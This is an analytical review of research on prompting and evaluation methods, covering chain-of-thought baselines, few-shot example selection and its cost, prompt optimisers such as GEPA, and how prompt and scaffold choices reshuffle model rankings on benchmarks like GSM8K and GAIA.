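Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, makes the stronger claim that a prompt which helps one model generation can harm the next. Khan tested three prompts on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with three OpenAI models. The first gave only the question. The second added a request to think step by step. The third, called "Sculpting", told the model that it was a pure mathematical reasoning engine and forbade it to use any common sense or outside knowledge.

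| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4o-mini, 100 problems | GPT-4o, 100 problems | GPT-5, 100 problems | GPT-5, 1,317 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 86 | 88 | 97 | 94.0 |
| Step by step | 91 | 93 | 99 | 96.4 |
| Sculpting | 93 | 97 | 97 | 94.0 |

Khan argues that Sculpting's rules stop GPT-4o from adding assumptions that the problem doesn't contain, but make GPT-5 too literal. One problem says that Ben's phone is "two times older" than a one-year-old phone. The expected reading is two years, but under Sculpting, GPT-5 took it to mean one year plus two.

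The finding that step-by-step prompting beats Sculpting on GPT-5 is well supported. Step-by-step prompting made 48 errors on the full benchmark and Sculpting made 79. McNemar's test would give a p-value below 0.01 even if the two prompts never failed on the same problem. The opposite result on GPT-4o is a lead of only four problems out of 100. Even if Sculpting solved every problem that step-by-step prompting solved, plus those four, the p-value would be 0.125. Khan ran the full benchmark only on GPT-5, so it is unknown whether Sculpting's lead on GPT-4o would hold on the other 1,217 problems.

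The results don't support the paper's title either. Adding one sentence that asked for step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-5's errors from 79 to 48, a larger proportional reduction than on GPT-4o-mini. Some of that reduction may be due to scoring, because the question-only prompt didn't ask for a labelled final answer, and the scoring rule took the last number in any reply without one. The study also used only one benchmark, one model family and one run per problem.

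### Whether newer models need less prompting

Newer models have superseded all the models in these studies, from Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 to Gemini 1.5 and GPT-5. More recent work suggests that whether newer models need less prompting depends on what the prompt supplies.

Much of the evidence on prompts that ask for reasoning supports the claim. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 2*, found that chain-of-thought prompts gave modest average gains on ordinary models. On reasoning models, which were trained to think before answering, the gains were marginal and responses took 20% to 80% longer. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared eight techniques on ten multiple-choice datasets using one answer-extraction rule. On eight models run without built-in reasoning, five reasoning prompts raised accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 points, with no significant difference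 among the five. On four reasoning models, no technique raised accuracy by more than 0.51 points. Turning on built-in reasoning raised accuracy by 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.

Whether a model still gained from a reasoning prompt there depended on its reasoning mode, not its release date. Mistral Large, from December 2025, was among the models that gained, and it is newer than some of those that did not.

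The measured gain from chain-of-thought also depends on how the experimenter measures performance without reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, point out that a model asked for the answer alone often reasons in writing anyway. They therefore added a second baseline, in which they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after at most 16 tokens. On competition mathematics, Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship run with its reasoning mode off, scored 2.7 points higher with chain-of-thought than when asked for the answer alone, and 16.0 points higher than on the second baseline.

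Their estimate of the link between the two figures is simple. If w is the share of requested answers that run past 16 tokens, the model keeps only 1 − w of the forced gain:

gain over requested answer ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answer

Qwen4-Max answered at length 79% of the time, so the formula gives (1 − 0.79) × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The formula worked well on mathematics but failed on a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where a long answer was often just a long name.

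So a strong model may benefit greatly from reasoning without needing to be told to reason. The 2.7 points matter to someone who types a question into Qwen4-Max, while the 16.0 matter to a researcher who wants to know what written reasoning contributes. Among 29 smaller open models, changing the baseline reversed which model gained more in about one in five pairs. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined, the baseline did not prevent the models from reasoning, which may explain some reports that stronger models gain less.

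Demonstrations have the same problem. Ariel and colleagues put five arithmetic questions with bare answers before each test question. Accuracy fell by 5.7 points when they asked for the answer and rose by 2.9 points when they forced the answer. The bare answers led the models to stop reasoning, and the share of long replies dropped from 44% to 4%. A researcher could report from this experiment that demonstrations hurt or help accuracy, depending on how the answer was obtained.

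Worked examples with full reasoning avoid that problem but have others. According to *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), they rarely work better than simply asking a strong model to reason, and mainly show it what form its answer should take. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes how they can mislead reasoning models. One model was given a worked problem about arranging the digits 1 to 8, then a question about divisibility by 22. It copied the trick of splitting the digits into two groups and overlooked the requirement that the last digit be even.

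The claim is weakest for demonstrations that give the model information it does not have. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to predict positions on an invented map whose places were named after fruit. GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus all improved substantially with examples, and GPT-6.1 Terra passed 80% with 32 of them. The researchers set reasoning to "none" or "low" and capped replies at 16 tokens, so the test does not show how much examples would help these models in normal use.

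Results are similar on specialised tasks. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), examples raised the models' average ROC-AUC from 0.552 to 0.648, while asking for step-by-step reasoning gave only 0.563. ROC-AUC is the probability that a model scores a patient who has the disease higher than one who does not, so guessing gives 0.5 and 0.648 is still poor. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) found that, for detecting illicit advertising with a Mistral model, retrieved examples beat random ones at almost every number of examples, and that the lead persisted in longer prompts.

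None of these studies repeats the 18-dataset comparison on a model from 2026, so the benefit of example selection for current models on ordinary tasks remains unmeasured. The comparison has also become harder to run. Ariel and colleagues note that users can no longer switch off reasoning in the flagship models of three leading developers, so anyone who wants a direct answer as a baseline has to ask for one or, where the service permits, write the start of the model's reply themselves.

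## What a method costs, and whether its complexity pays

A method that tries 24 prompts and keeps the best will usually beat one that tries a single prompt, even if its prompts are no better on average. A results table with one accuracy per method doesn't show this difference in effort, so it favours methods that search more. Anyone who adopts the winning method then has to do the same search.

### Counting the model calls

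*Rethinking the Evaluation of In-Context Learning for LLMs* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes reporting a method's configuration cost next to its accuracy. Configuration cost is the number of calls to the target model that a method makes while it selects and orders demonstrations. Its example is GlobalE, Lu and colleagues' search for the order with the most evenly spread predictions. Trying all 24 orders of four demonstrations on the 872 validation reviews of SST-2 takes 24 × 872 = 20,928 calls before the method answers any new questions.

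Other methods make anywhere from no calls to the language model to hundreds of thousands. Random selection makes none, and TopK runs only a small embedding model. DataModel, which runs many trial prompts and estimates from the results how much each example helps, made 100,000 calls on SST-2 and 300,000 on TREC. When Yu and colleagues varied the number of calls for six methods on two datasets, accuracy generally rose with the number of calls.

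They then compared the methods twice on four classification datasets. The first comparison set no limit on calls to the model. The second gave every method that calls the model the same limit of 7,200 calls on three of the datasets and 2,400 on AG News.

| Average accuracy (%) | GPT-2 XL, own budget | GPT-2 XL, equal budget | OPT-2.7B, own budget | OPT-2.7B, equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.7 | 44.4 | 54.2 | 53.9 |
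| GlobalE (random examples, searched order) | 52.4 | 47.5 | 62.1 | 58.6 |
| MDL (random examples, searched order) | 49.2 | 48.8 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| DataModel | 63.2 | 60.4 | 73.1 | 73.7 |
| TopK | 70.4 | 63.9 | 76.2 | 72.3 |
| TopK, then MDL | 73.4 | 68.2 | 78.0 | 75.5 |

GlobalE leads MDL on both models when each spends freely and trails it at equal cost. On OPT-2.7B, TopK and DataModel also swap places.

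Yu and colleagues attribute GlobalE's early lead to its heavier computation, but their own call counts don't fit that explanation. GlobalE made about 84,000 calls over the four datasets and MDL about 83,300, and on AG News MDL made more calls and still lost. A more likely cause is the number of test questions. GlobalE searches once and uses the winning order for every question, while MDL searches again for each question. The second comparison used only 300 test questions per dataset, and 100 for AG News. With 7,200 calls, MDL could therefore try 24 arrangements per question, up from ten on SST-2, while GlobalE had to judge its orders on about a third as many validation reviews as before.

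In a service that answers 100,000 questions, MDL would need a million calls at ten arrangements per question, while GlobalE would still need 20,928.

The number of calls does not explain the other swap either. TopK makes no calls in either comparison, yet its score on OPT-2.7B fell 3.9 points, probably because the researchers also cut the pool to 300 examples, which left fewer close neighbours to find. DataModel had 97% fewer calls, and its score rose 0.7 points.

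Both reversals are also small next to the noise, and the models date from 2019 and 2022. In the second comparison, GlobalE's accuracy on SST-2 with GPT-2 XL had a standard deviation of 17 points between runs. Its average over four datasets and five runs had a standard error of about 2.5 points, larger than MDL's lead of 1.4. The stronger argument for reporting the number of calls is that the same method scores higher when it makes more of them. TopK, which makes no calls, beat GlobalE by 14 to 18 points when GlobalE could make many, though on datasets where similar texts often share a label.

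### Letting a small model do the search

Yu and colleagues' remedy is to choose and order the demonstrations with a small model, then use the result on a large one. They report a configuration cost of zero because their definition counts only calls to the large model. The method still makes thousands of calls to the small model, but these are cheap.

They tested GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, as the chooser of demonstrations for OPT-6.7B and OPT-13B. They compared its choices with those the large model made for itself, using three methods and averaging over three datasets. The small model's choices scored 0.6 to 3.4 points lower in five of six comparisons and 0.2 points higher in the sixth. The small and large models mostly picked different examples. For DataModel, the overlap was between 12% and 26% on three of the four datasets, so quite different sets must have been about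 equally good.

The strategy also beat random examples on two commercial models, with a 22-point gain on TREC using GPT-3.5 Turbo. But Yu and colleagues didn't test plain TopK on those models. TopK also needs no model calls, and it may account for most of that gain.

Purohit, V and colleagues (2025) also reuse a search across models in *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*. They chose fixed sets of five worked examples with Mistral-7B and used them on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 79.9% on GSM8K arithmetic, against 67.8% with random examples. They did not run the same search on GPT-3.5 Turbo itself, so the accuracy lost in transfer is unknown.

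CASE fits a running estimate of how good each example set is and uses its next calls on the sets it is least sure about. It needed 480 calls on GSM8K, where the previous best method needed 3,619. The CASE paper also tests a much simpler search that scores each candidate set once and keeps the best. Averaged over five datasets, random examples scored 61.6%, the simple search 68.5% and CASE 72.5%, so the simple search achieved nearly two-thirds of CASE's gain over random examples. The paper doesn't report how many calls the simple search used.

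### Better instructions or better examples

Papers on optimising instructions or choosing examples often leave the other part of the prompt untuned. Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, gave each approach 32 prompt evaluations, with every evaluation a full pass over the validation set. With 50 validation questions, that would be 1,600 calls per approach.

The instruction methods used a stronger model to rewrite the instruction. The best of them, ProTeGi, had that model critique the wrong answers first. The example methods needed no extra labels because they drew their candidates from the target model's own correct answers to the validation questions, including its reasoning. The simplest method tried 32 random sets of three examples and kept the best. Another, mutation, repeatedly replaced one example in the best set so far.

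These are the results on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, with Google's PaLM 2:

| Accuracy (%) | No examples | Three random examples | Three examples found by mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 60.3 | 66.9 | 72.9 |
| Instruction optimised by ProTeGi | 68.1 | 70.8 | 77.3 |

The fair comparison is between methods that used the same number of evaluations. After 32 evaluations each, the plain instruction with searched examples scored 72.9% and the optimised instruction with random examples scored 70.8%. The 77.3% result took 64 evaluations. These counts leave out the instruction methods' calls to the stronger model, so if anything they favour those methods. Choosing the examples most similar to the question did no better than choosing at random (66.1% with the plain instruction).

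Wan and colleagues give several reasons why examples usually did better. Models copy a demonstrated procedure more reliably than they follow a description of it. In a task about dancers who keep swapping partners, examples that listed every swap raised accuracy from 38% to 86%. On a sarcasm task, where step-by-step reasoning doesn't help, the best examples gave only the answer, and the model did the same even though the instruction told it to work in steps.

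Examples chosen by search also generalised better to new questions. On MMLU, optimised instructions matched or beat examples on the validation set, but the gain didn't carry over to the test set.

Some optimised instructions also contained examples. ProTeGi's best instruction for a task on adjective order included worked questions copied from the model's earlier mistakes. The full instruction scored 84.5%. Without the copied questions it scored 71.0%, and the copied questions alone scored 80.5%.

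A method can optimize both instructions and examples. Splitting the 32 evaluations between the two beat using them all on either one, and the best split came close to the result with twice as many evaluations.

The lead of searched examples over ProTeGi's instruction was already smaller on Gemini 1.5 Flash, the newest model in the study. The plain instruction with searched examples scored 82.4% or 83.3%, depending on the search method, and ProTeGi's instruction with random examples scored 82.4%.

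### Whether examples still win

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, report a reversal, in which optimising instructions alone beat optimising instructions and examples together. Their optimiser runs the current prompt on a few questions, then has a model read the transcripts and feedback and rewrite the instruction. It keeps every prompt that is best on at least one validation question and picks the next one to improve from that group. On six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA averaged 65.2%, compared with 58.7% for MIPROv2, which optimises both, and 53.0% for the starting prompt. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the result to newer models' better grasp of instructions as well as GEPA's design.

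This comparison changes both the search method and the content of the prompt, so it can't separate the two explanations. The same table has a better test, because MIPROv2 also ran without examples. It averaged 58.7% with examples and 57.1% without them, but that lead depends entirely on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents. There, the version with examples scored 58.0%, and the version without them scored 38.0%, the same as the starting prompt. On the other five tasks, the version without examples was ahead by 2.2 points on average, and by 8.5 points on PUPA, a privacy task. Each of these results could be fair for its task, but none of them tests Wan and colleagues' strongest competitor, a plain instruction with searched examples.

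Smaller tests are no more conclusive. *MoPrO-SD* (2026), on detecting a writer's stance, added retrieved examples to instructions it had already optimised. Accuracy rose for some of the five models and four datasets and fell for others, and three examples per class were not consistently better than one. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) scored 95 when searching with examples and 91 when searching without them at a matched budget, but the two searches used different optimisers on a single writing task. Krazius and colleagues' comparison on GPT-4o-mini found no clear difference between its leading techniques.

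It can no longer be assumed that examples beat instructions, but the opposite is unproven too. The design of Wan and colleagues' comparison does carry over to other papers. It gives each method the same number of tries and tunes the simple option too.

### Elaborate search against simple search

*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) applied that design to GEPA. Its control draws a few random training examples, has a model write an instruction from them, scores the instruction on a fixed validation sample, and keeps it if it beats the best so far. The control doesn't use transcripts or edit earlier instructions, and the final prompt doesn't include the examples.

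| GPT-4.1 mini, average of six tasks | Accuracy (%) | Runs during search | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 50.2 | none | $0.43 |
| MIPROv2 | 56.9 | 3,936 | $10.84 |
| GEPA | 61.1 | 3,936 | $11.34 |
| Simple control | 61.1 | 1,761 | $7.70 |

The dollar figures include the cost of the final test. GEPA and the control tied in average accuracy, but GEPA was 6 points ahead on HotpotQA and nearly 5 on one set of mathematics problems, while the control was 5 points ahead on HoVer, a fact-checking task, and 4 on PUPA. Each result comes from a single run, so gaps of this size on one task may not recur if the runs are repeated.

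The control's number of runs on HoVer also changed during the study. It scored 45.7% with 620 runs, and Chen then reported 54.7% with 7,068 runs. If the 620-run score were used instead, the control would average 59.6% with about 690 runs per task, 1.5 points behind GEPA while using less than a fifth as many runs.

More search did not always help. Tripling the control's runs on the mathematics problems raised its validation score but lowered its test score, which is another case of the winner's advantage.

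Chen also tested StablePrompt, which trains its prompt-writing model by reinforcement learning. Without the training, the method cost about a third as much, and its accuracy on two groups of classification tasks changed by 0.4 points. The training added 1.8 points on MMLU and 2.3 on open-ended tasks. A simple search therefore achieved much of the gain of the complicated ones, and the rest came from particular kinds of task.

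A small budget can change how optimisers rank. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six optimisers 250 calls each on seven benchmarks and five models. GEPA returned its starting prompt unchanged in 86% of runs. It begins by scoring that prompt on up to 300 validation questions, so the budget often ran out before it had found anything better. GEPA averaged 59.9%, behind MIPROv2 at 61.0%, although it had beaten MIPROv2 by 4.3 points in Chen's study with far more runs. The two studies used different models and mostly different benchmarks, so the budget is probably not the only reason the ranking changed.

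Liu, Wang and colleagues' own method, BudgetAPO, came first with 63.5%. It uses 16 calls to measure how noisy a task is and sets the size of its validation sample accordingly. The low cap suits it, and on one model, Gemma-4-31B, its score stopped rising at about 250 calls. GEPA matched it there at 1,000 calls (71.9% against 71.6%). Users with 250 and 1,000 calls could reasonably choose different optimisers, so a paper should plot accuracy against budget instead of reporting it at a single budget.

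Instructions found by search for one model can also be reused on another. The instructions GEPA wrote for the small Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for instructions written for GPT-4.1 mini itself.

### Costs that recur with every question

Search is a one-off cost, and each further question makes it cheaper per answer. Selecting new examples for each question costs the same every time. Shu and Du measured that time on one graphics processor, with ten demonstrations per question:

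| Seconds per MRPC question | Selecting examples | Answering |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000005 | 1.11 |
| TopK | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| LLM Retriever | 0.83 | 12.81 |
| UPRISE | 3.06 | 3.67 |
| CBDS | 5.44 | 1.82 |

With TopK, selecting examples takes much less time than answering the question, while with CBDS it takes three times as long as answering. The answering times differ partly because different programs ran the methods. The table also excludes computation done in advance. Training CBDS's concept model took 30 hours, which adds 10.8 seconds per question when spread over 10,000 questions and about a tenth of a second when spread over a million.

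Demonstrations also lengthen the prompt, and the model has to process them for every question unless the results are cached. A server can store the intermediate results a model computes for each token and reuse them for another prompt that starts with exactly the same text. If every prompt begins with the same examples and ends with the question, the model needs to process only the question once the examples are cached. If TopK changes the first example, the server can't reuse anything after that point.

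*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) measures the arithmetic that Llama 3.1 8B performs per GSM8K question, assuming replies of 128 tokens. The model needed 3,180 billion operations without examples and 29,350 billion with eight worked examples, or 3,340 billion if the results of processing those examples were cached. The paper proposes replacing the examples with a small adjustment inside the model. Preparing the adjustment takes as much computation as 32 eight-example prompts, which the paper calculates is recovered after about 36 questions if the examples would otherwise be uncached. Compared with cached examples, the adjustment saves only 160 billion operations per question, so recovering the computation would take about 5,900 questions.

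Caching matters less when replies are long. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) notes that the compute needed to read a prompt grows with the square of its length, but that on hard science questions a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning, which then takes most of the compute.

Some methods keep part of the benefit of both fixed and similar examples. The mix of the two that Golchin and colleagues proposed cut the cost of answering by up to a factor of ten. *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (2025) stores the results for separate blocks of examples and joins the blocks that each question needs. That requires control over the model's internals, which users of a commercial service usually don't have.

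Optimised instructions also add tokens to every call. Agrawal and colleagues stress that GEPA's prompts are up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's. In Chen's runs the difference was at most 1.7 times, and GEPA's prompts were longer on the two mathematics tasks. The simple control had the shortest prompts on every task, with 591 tokens on HotpotQA against 2,105 for GEPA.

### When the extra cost is worth paying

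A user deciding between methods can start from a simple method, tuned with the same search budget as the elaborate one. Let g be the elaborate method's gain in accuracy over it, v the value of one more right answer, d the extra running cost per question, and C any extra cost of the search. Over N questions, the elaborate method is worth

N × (g × v − d) − C

If g × v is smaller than d, the method loses money on every question, no matter how many it is used for. If g × v is larger, the method pays for itself once N exceeds C / (g × v − d). Because g is an estimate, the calculation should be repeated with the low end of its interval.

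The figures in this example are invented. A company uses a language model to sort customer messages, and correcting each wrong answer costs $1 of staff time. Using the model costs $5 per million tokens of new input, $0.50 per million of cached input and $25 per million of output. The examples take up 2,000 tokens, and the message and reply take up 200 each.

| Cost per question | Fixed examples, cached | New examples each time |
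|---|---|---|
| Reading the examples | $0.001 | $0.010 |
| Reading the message | $0.001 | $0.001 |
| Writing the reply | $0.005 | $0.005 |
| Total | $0.007 | $0.016 |

The company compares three options on 2,000 fresh test questions. Untuned fixed examples score 78%. The simple search, which scores 114 random sets on 200 validation questions and keeps the best, reaches 80%. It makes 22,800 calls at $0.007 each, or about $160. A trained retriever, which picks new examples for each question, scores 82%. Its training takes only 10,000 calls, but each costs $0.016 because the examples change from call to call, so the total is also $160. Giving both methods the same number of calls would therefore have given them unequal budgets.

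With Miller's assumption about how much results vary between questions, the retriever's two-point lead over the simple search has a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 3.5 points. The savings compared with untuned examples, after paying for the search, are:

| Net saving | 2,000 questions | 100,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple search | −$120 | $1,840 |
| Retriever, if its lead is 2 points | −$98 | $2,940 |
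| Retriever, if its lead is 0.5 points | −$128 | $1,440 |

Both searches are worth their price for 100,000 questions, but not for 2,000. At 100,000, the choice between them depends on how much more accurate the retriever really is. It costs $0.009 more per question, so it has to be at least 0.9 points more accurate to be the better buy, and the test results don't rule out a smaller lead. If the estimated lead stayed at two points, about 3,500 test questions would be enough to rule that out.

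The threshold depends on the discount for cached text. Without it, both options would cost $0.016 per question to run, and any real lead would justify the retriever, provided that the simple search had the same $160 budget.

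## How prompt and scaffold choices change model rankings and capability estimates

The choice of prompt also affects which model scores higher and whether any model appears able to do a given job, which is what most readers of benchmark tables want to know. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites an earlier forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the software tasks in one benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2% with thorough elicitation. The lower score alone would have underestimated the model by about 29 percentage points.

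A score is normally a lower bound on what a model can do, because another set-up might produce a higher one. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, treats its own results as reasonable lower bounds. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the set-up for two of the models it tested and less on the others, so some of its bounds are probably tighter than others.

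A score is not a lower bound on a model's ability if something other than ability raised it. The model may have memorised the answers, or the evaluator may have tried many set-ups and reported the one that scored highest by luck. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) cites a review of ten widely used benchmarks, seven of which had tasks that a trivial program could pass or graders that gave credit for wrong work. When the benchmark is sound, a high score shows that the model can do the task, but a low score may only reflect a poor prompt.

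### Two fair ways to compare models

An evaluator can give two models the same prompt, or search for the best prompt for each. The results differ when one model gains more from the search than the other. Let G(M) be the number of points that model M gains when the evaluator replaces the shared prompt with M's best one. If M leads N by d points on the shared prompt, N overtakes it after tuning whenever

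G(N) − G(M) > d

Suppose, with invented numbers, that model M scores 80% on a shared prompt and model N scores 76%. Tuning the prompt for each model raises M to 84% and N to 86%. The ranking reverses because N gains six points more than M, which is more than M's original lead of four.

The same-prompt test suits people who will use a prompt unchanged, such as someone typing a question into a chat window or a company that wants to switch models without rewriting its prompts. The test can favor M if a developer wrote the prompt while trying it out on M, because the prompt is then already tuned for M. Averaging over many wordings, as in the template experiments, makes this bias less likely to matter.

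The best-prompt test suits a company that has one task and will tune the prompt for whichever model it buys. It also comes closer to measuring what each model can do. Its result depends on how well the evaluator searches for prompts, so each model needs the same number of tries. Even then, the search method may suit one model better than another, and the best prompt it finds gives only a lower bound on the model's capability.

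### Five models before and after tuning

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, ran both tests on five models from 2024. Three were closed commercial models and two were open, with 8 billion and 123 billion parameters. The researchers, most of them at the software company SAP, withheld the models' names for confidentiality. They used three public datasets and five of SAP's own, which covered tasks such as sorting requests to a digital assistant and extracting data from delivery notes.

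For each model and dataset, they started from the shared prompt and had GPT-4o criticise the model's answers and rewrite the instruction. They kept a new instruction only if it scored higher on up to 100 validation questions. On the public datasets they also tried a method that optimises instructions and examples together. The table gives Kendall's tau between the ranking of the models on the shared prompt and their ranking after tuning:

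| Dataset | Tuned instructions | Tuned instructions and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting assistant requests | 0.95 | – |
| Questions about product documentation | 0.53 | – |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Delivery notes | 0.40 | – |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| Database queries | 0.00 | – |
| OpenbookQA (science questions) | −0.11 | 0.40 |
| Consultancy questions | −0.40 | – |
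| Mean | 0.23 | 0.36 |

A tau of 0.23 means that about six of the ten pairs of models keep their order, compared with five if the two rankings were unrelated. The two column means are not comparable because they cover different datasets. On the three public datasets, tuning instructions alone gives a mean tau of only 0.13.

On GSM8K, one of the commercial models led with the shared prompt, but after either kind of tuning, the smaller of the two open models, with 8 billion parameters, came first. This change may be a real response to better instructions, but part of it may also come from answer format, since the researchers found that tuning often helped by getting models to follow the requested format. One commercial model, for example, returned empty fields for delivery notes until it received a better prompt.

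The main weakness is that the researchers ran each optimisation only once. A second run would have produced different prompts and perhaps a different ranking, so some of the reshuffling may be due to chance. They could test this by tuning every model twice and comparing the two tuned rankings. If the tau between those rankings were also about 0.2, the experiment would show little about the models. Some models even scored lower after tuning, which can happen when the winning instruction scored well on the validation set by chance.

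Tau can also be low because the models' scores are close. Tuning barely helped on OpenbookQA, where the models already did well, so a fraction of a point may have been enough to change the order. The results still support the claim that a ranking on one shared prompt is a poor guide to which model will be best after tuning, but they don't show how poor. They also come from models that did not reason at length before answering.

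### Putting any model first

Tuning one model but not its competitors is easier to do by accident, because many leaderboards let each developer supply the prompt for its own model. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, examined this for embedding models, which TopK uses to find similar examples. Recent embedding models also accept an instruction that describes the task. The study used six open models and 11 English datasets from MTEB, a public benchmark, and had three language models write about 40 plausible instructions for each dataset.

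Kostiuk and Enevoldsen then recalculated the leaderboard, giving one model its best prompt on every dataset and the other five their worst. Each of the six models came first when it was favoured in this way, including bge-small, which was last under the default prompts. They describe this as an upper bound on manipulation, because in a public leaderboard no developer controls the prompts of its rivals. It could happen in a paper whose authors choose all the prompts.

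In a milder version, closer to ordinary practice, bge-large received its best prompts while the other models kept their defaults, and it rose from fifth place to third. A developer could gain this kind of advantage without intending to cheat, by reporting the prompt that worked best during development. Most of the models did have published scores above their median across the 40 or so prompts. But the default prompts sometimes did poorly, and on three datasets the published scores of the BGE models, which include bge-small and bge-large, were near the bottom of the range.

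The size of these shifts was measured on small models, with at most 0.6 billion parameters. The "best" prompts were also chosen by their test scores, so part of their advantage would disappear on new data. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend reporting the whole spread of scores over several prompts, which would show whether two models' ranges overlap.

### Three scaffolds on one benchmark

Many current systems are agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search. The program that manages the model's steps, tools and roles is called a scaffold, and it affects scores much as a prompt does.

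Starace compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In ReAct, the most common design, one model alternates between thinking and using a tool. In planner-actor-rater, one model takes three roles, dividing the task into parts, carrying them out and reviewing progress. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without any tools and then follows it in a fresh conversation.

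Five models tried each question three times with each scaffold. They were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, in descending order of capability, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold on the 53 easier questions (Level 1) and the 86 harder ones (Level 2). A software fault interrupted many of the Anthropic runs, so Starace calculated the gaps with and without them:

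| Gap in accuracy (points) | Level 1, faulty runs left out | Level 2, faulty runs left out | Level 2, all failed runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The largest gap between scaffolds is 28 points for Opus, which scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The Anthropic models fit this prediction at Level 1, where the gap fell from 25 points to 3, but not at Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap. The gap therefore did not shrink steadily with capability, although this comparison covers only three models from one company.

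The smallest gaps may be noise. If three equally good scaffolds had 80% accuracy on the Level 2 questions and their scores were independent, chance alone would produce an average gap of 4 to 7 points. The expected gap is somewhat smaller here because the scaffolds were tested on the same questions. GPT-5.5's gap of 6 points is about that size.

The scaffold also affects which model looks best. In the published Level 2 figures, GPT-5.5 scored about 76% with ReAct, Gemini 69% and Opus 56%. With planner-actor-rater, Opus led with 84%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 78% and Gemini at 75%. That reversal disappears if interrupted runs count as wrong, because Opus then scores about 70% with planner-actor-rater and is still last of the three. With planner-then-executor, Gemini beat GPT-5.5 by 86% to 82%, a small lead on 86 questions.

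The 28-point gap also reflects a difference in tools. ReAct ran with a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor, so any comparison with ReAct reflects the tools as well as how the scaffold organises the work. The two scaffolds with identical tools give a cleaner comparison, and Gemini's Level 2 accuracy differed by 11 points between them (75% against 86%). Haiku scored 23% at Level 1 with planner-then-executor, clearly below its results with either of the other scaffolds.

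Starace also ran every model with its built-in reasoning switched off to limit costs, although the preregistered plan had it on. Reasoning may already supply some of the planning that a scaffold imposes, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished, and half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete. These limitations don't overturn the main finding, but 28 points is better read as the top of the range in one experiment than as a typical effect.

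Small scaffold studies are also vulnerable to run-to-run variation. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service-style tasks by up to four tasks. But rerunning Claude Sonnet with an unchanged configuration moved its score by two tasks, from 73% to 87%. The study therefore presents the scaffold differences as estimates and does not test them for significance.

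### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

Starace cites Ndzomga's finding that rankings stay stable when scaffolds change. This seems to contradict the GAIA results, but the two studies addressed different questions. Ndzomga studied whether a benchmark could rank agents with fewer tasks, and proposed keeping only those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. To test this on unfamiliar scaffolds, Ndzomga chose tasks using the results from all scaffolds but one, then used them to rank agents built on the one left out.

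The ranking on the reduced set had an average Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the ranking on the full benchmark, but predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less accurate. Each agent in this test is a fixed pair of model and scaffold, and both rankings come from the same runs, since the reduced set is part of the full one. The result shows that a well-chosen part of a benchmark can stand in for the whole, but not that a model that beats another with ReAct will also beat it with a different scaffold.

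Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, tested that directly. They used much of the same data, which comes from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that runs agents on nine benchmarks under common conditions. From 29,923 runs, they estimated how much of the variation came from the models themselves and how much from particular models suiting particular scaffolds. Call these variances V_M and V_MA. With unlimited tasks and A scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

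reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MA / A)

The reliability is 1 if the ranking would recur with other scaffolds and near 0 if it would not. If the two variances are equal, it is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four. The number of tasks doesn't appear in the formula, for the same reason that more questions per dataset could not make up for too few datasets in the comparison of prompting methods.

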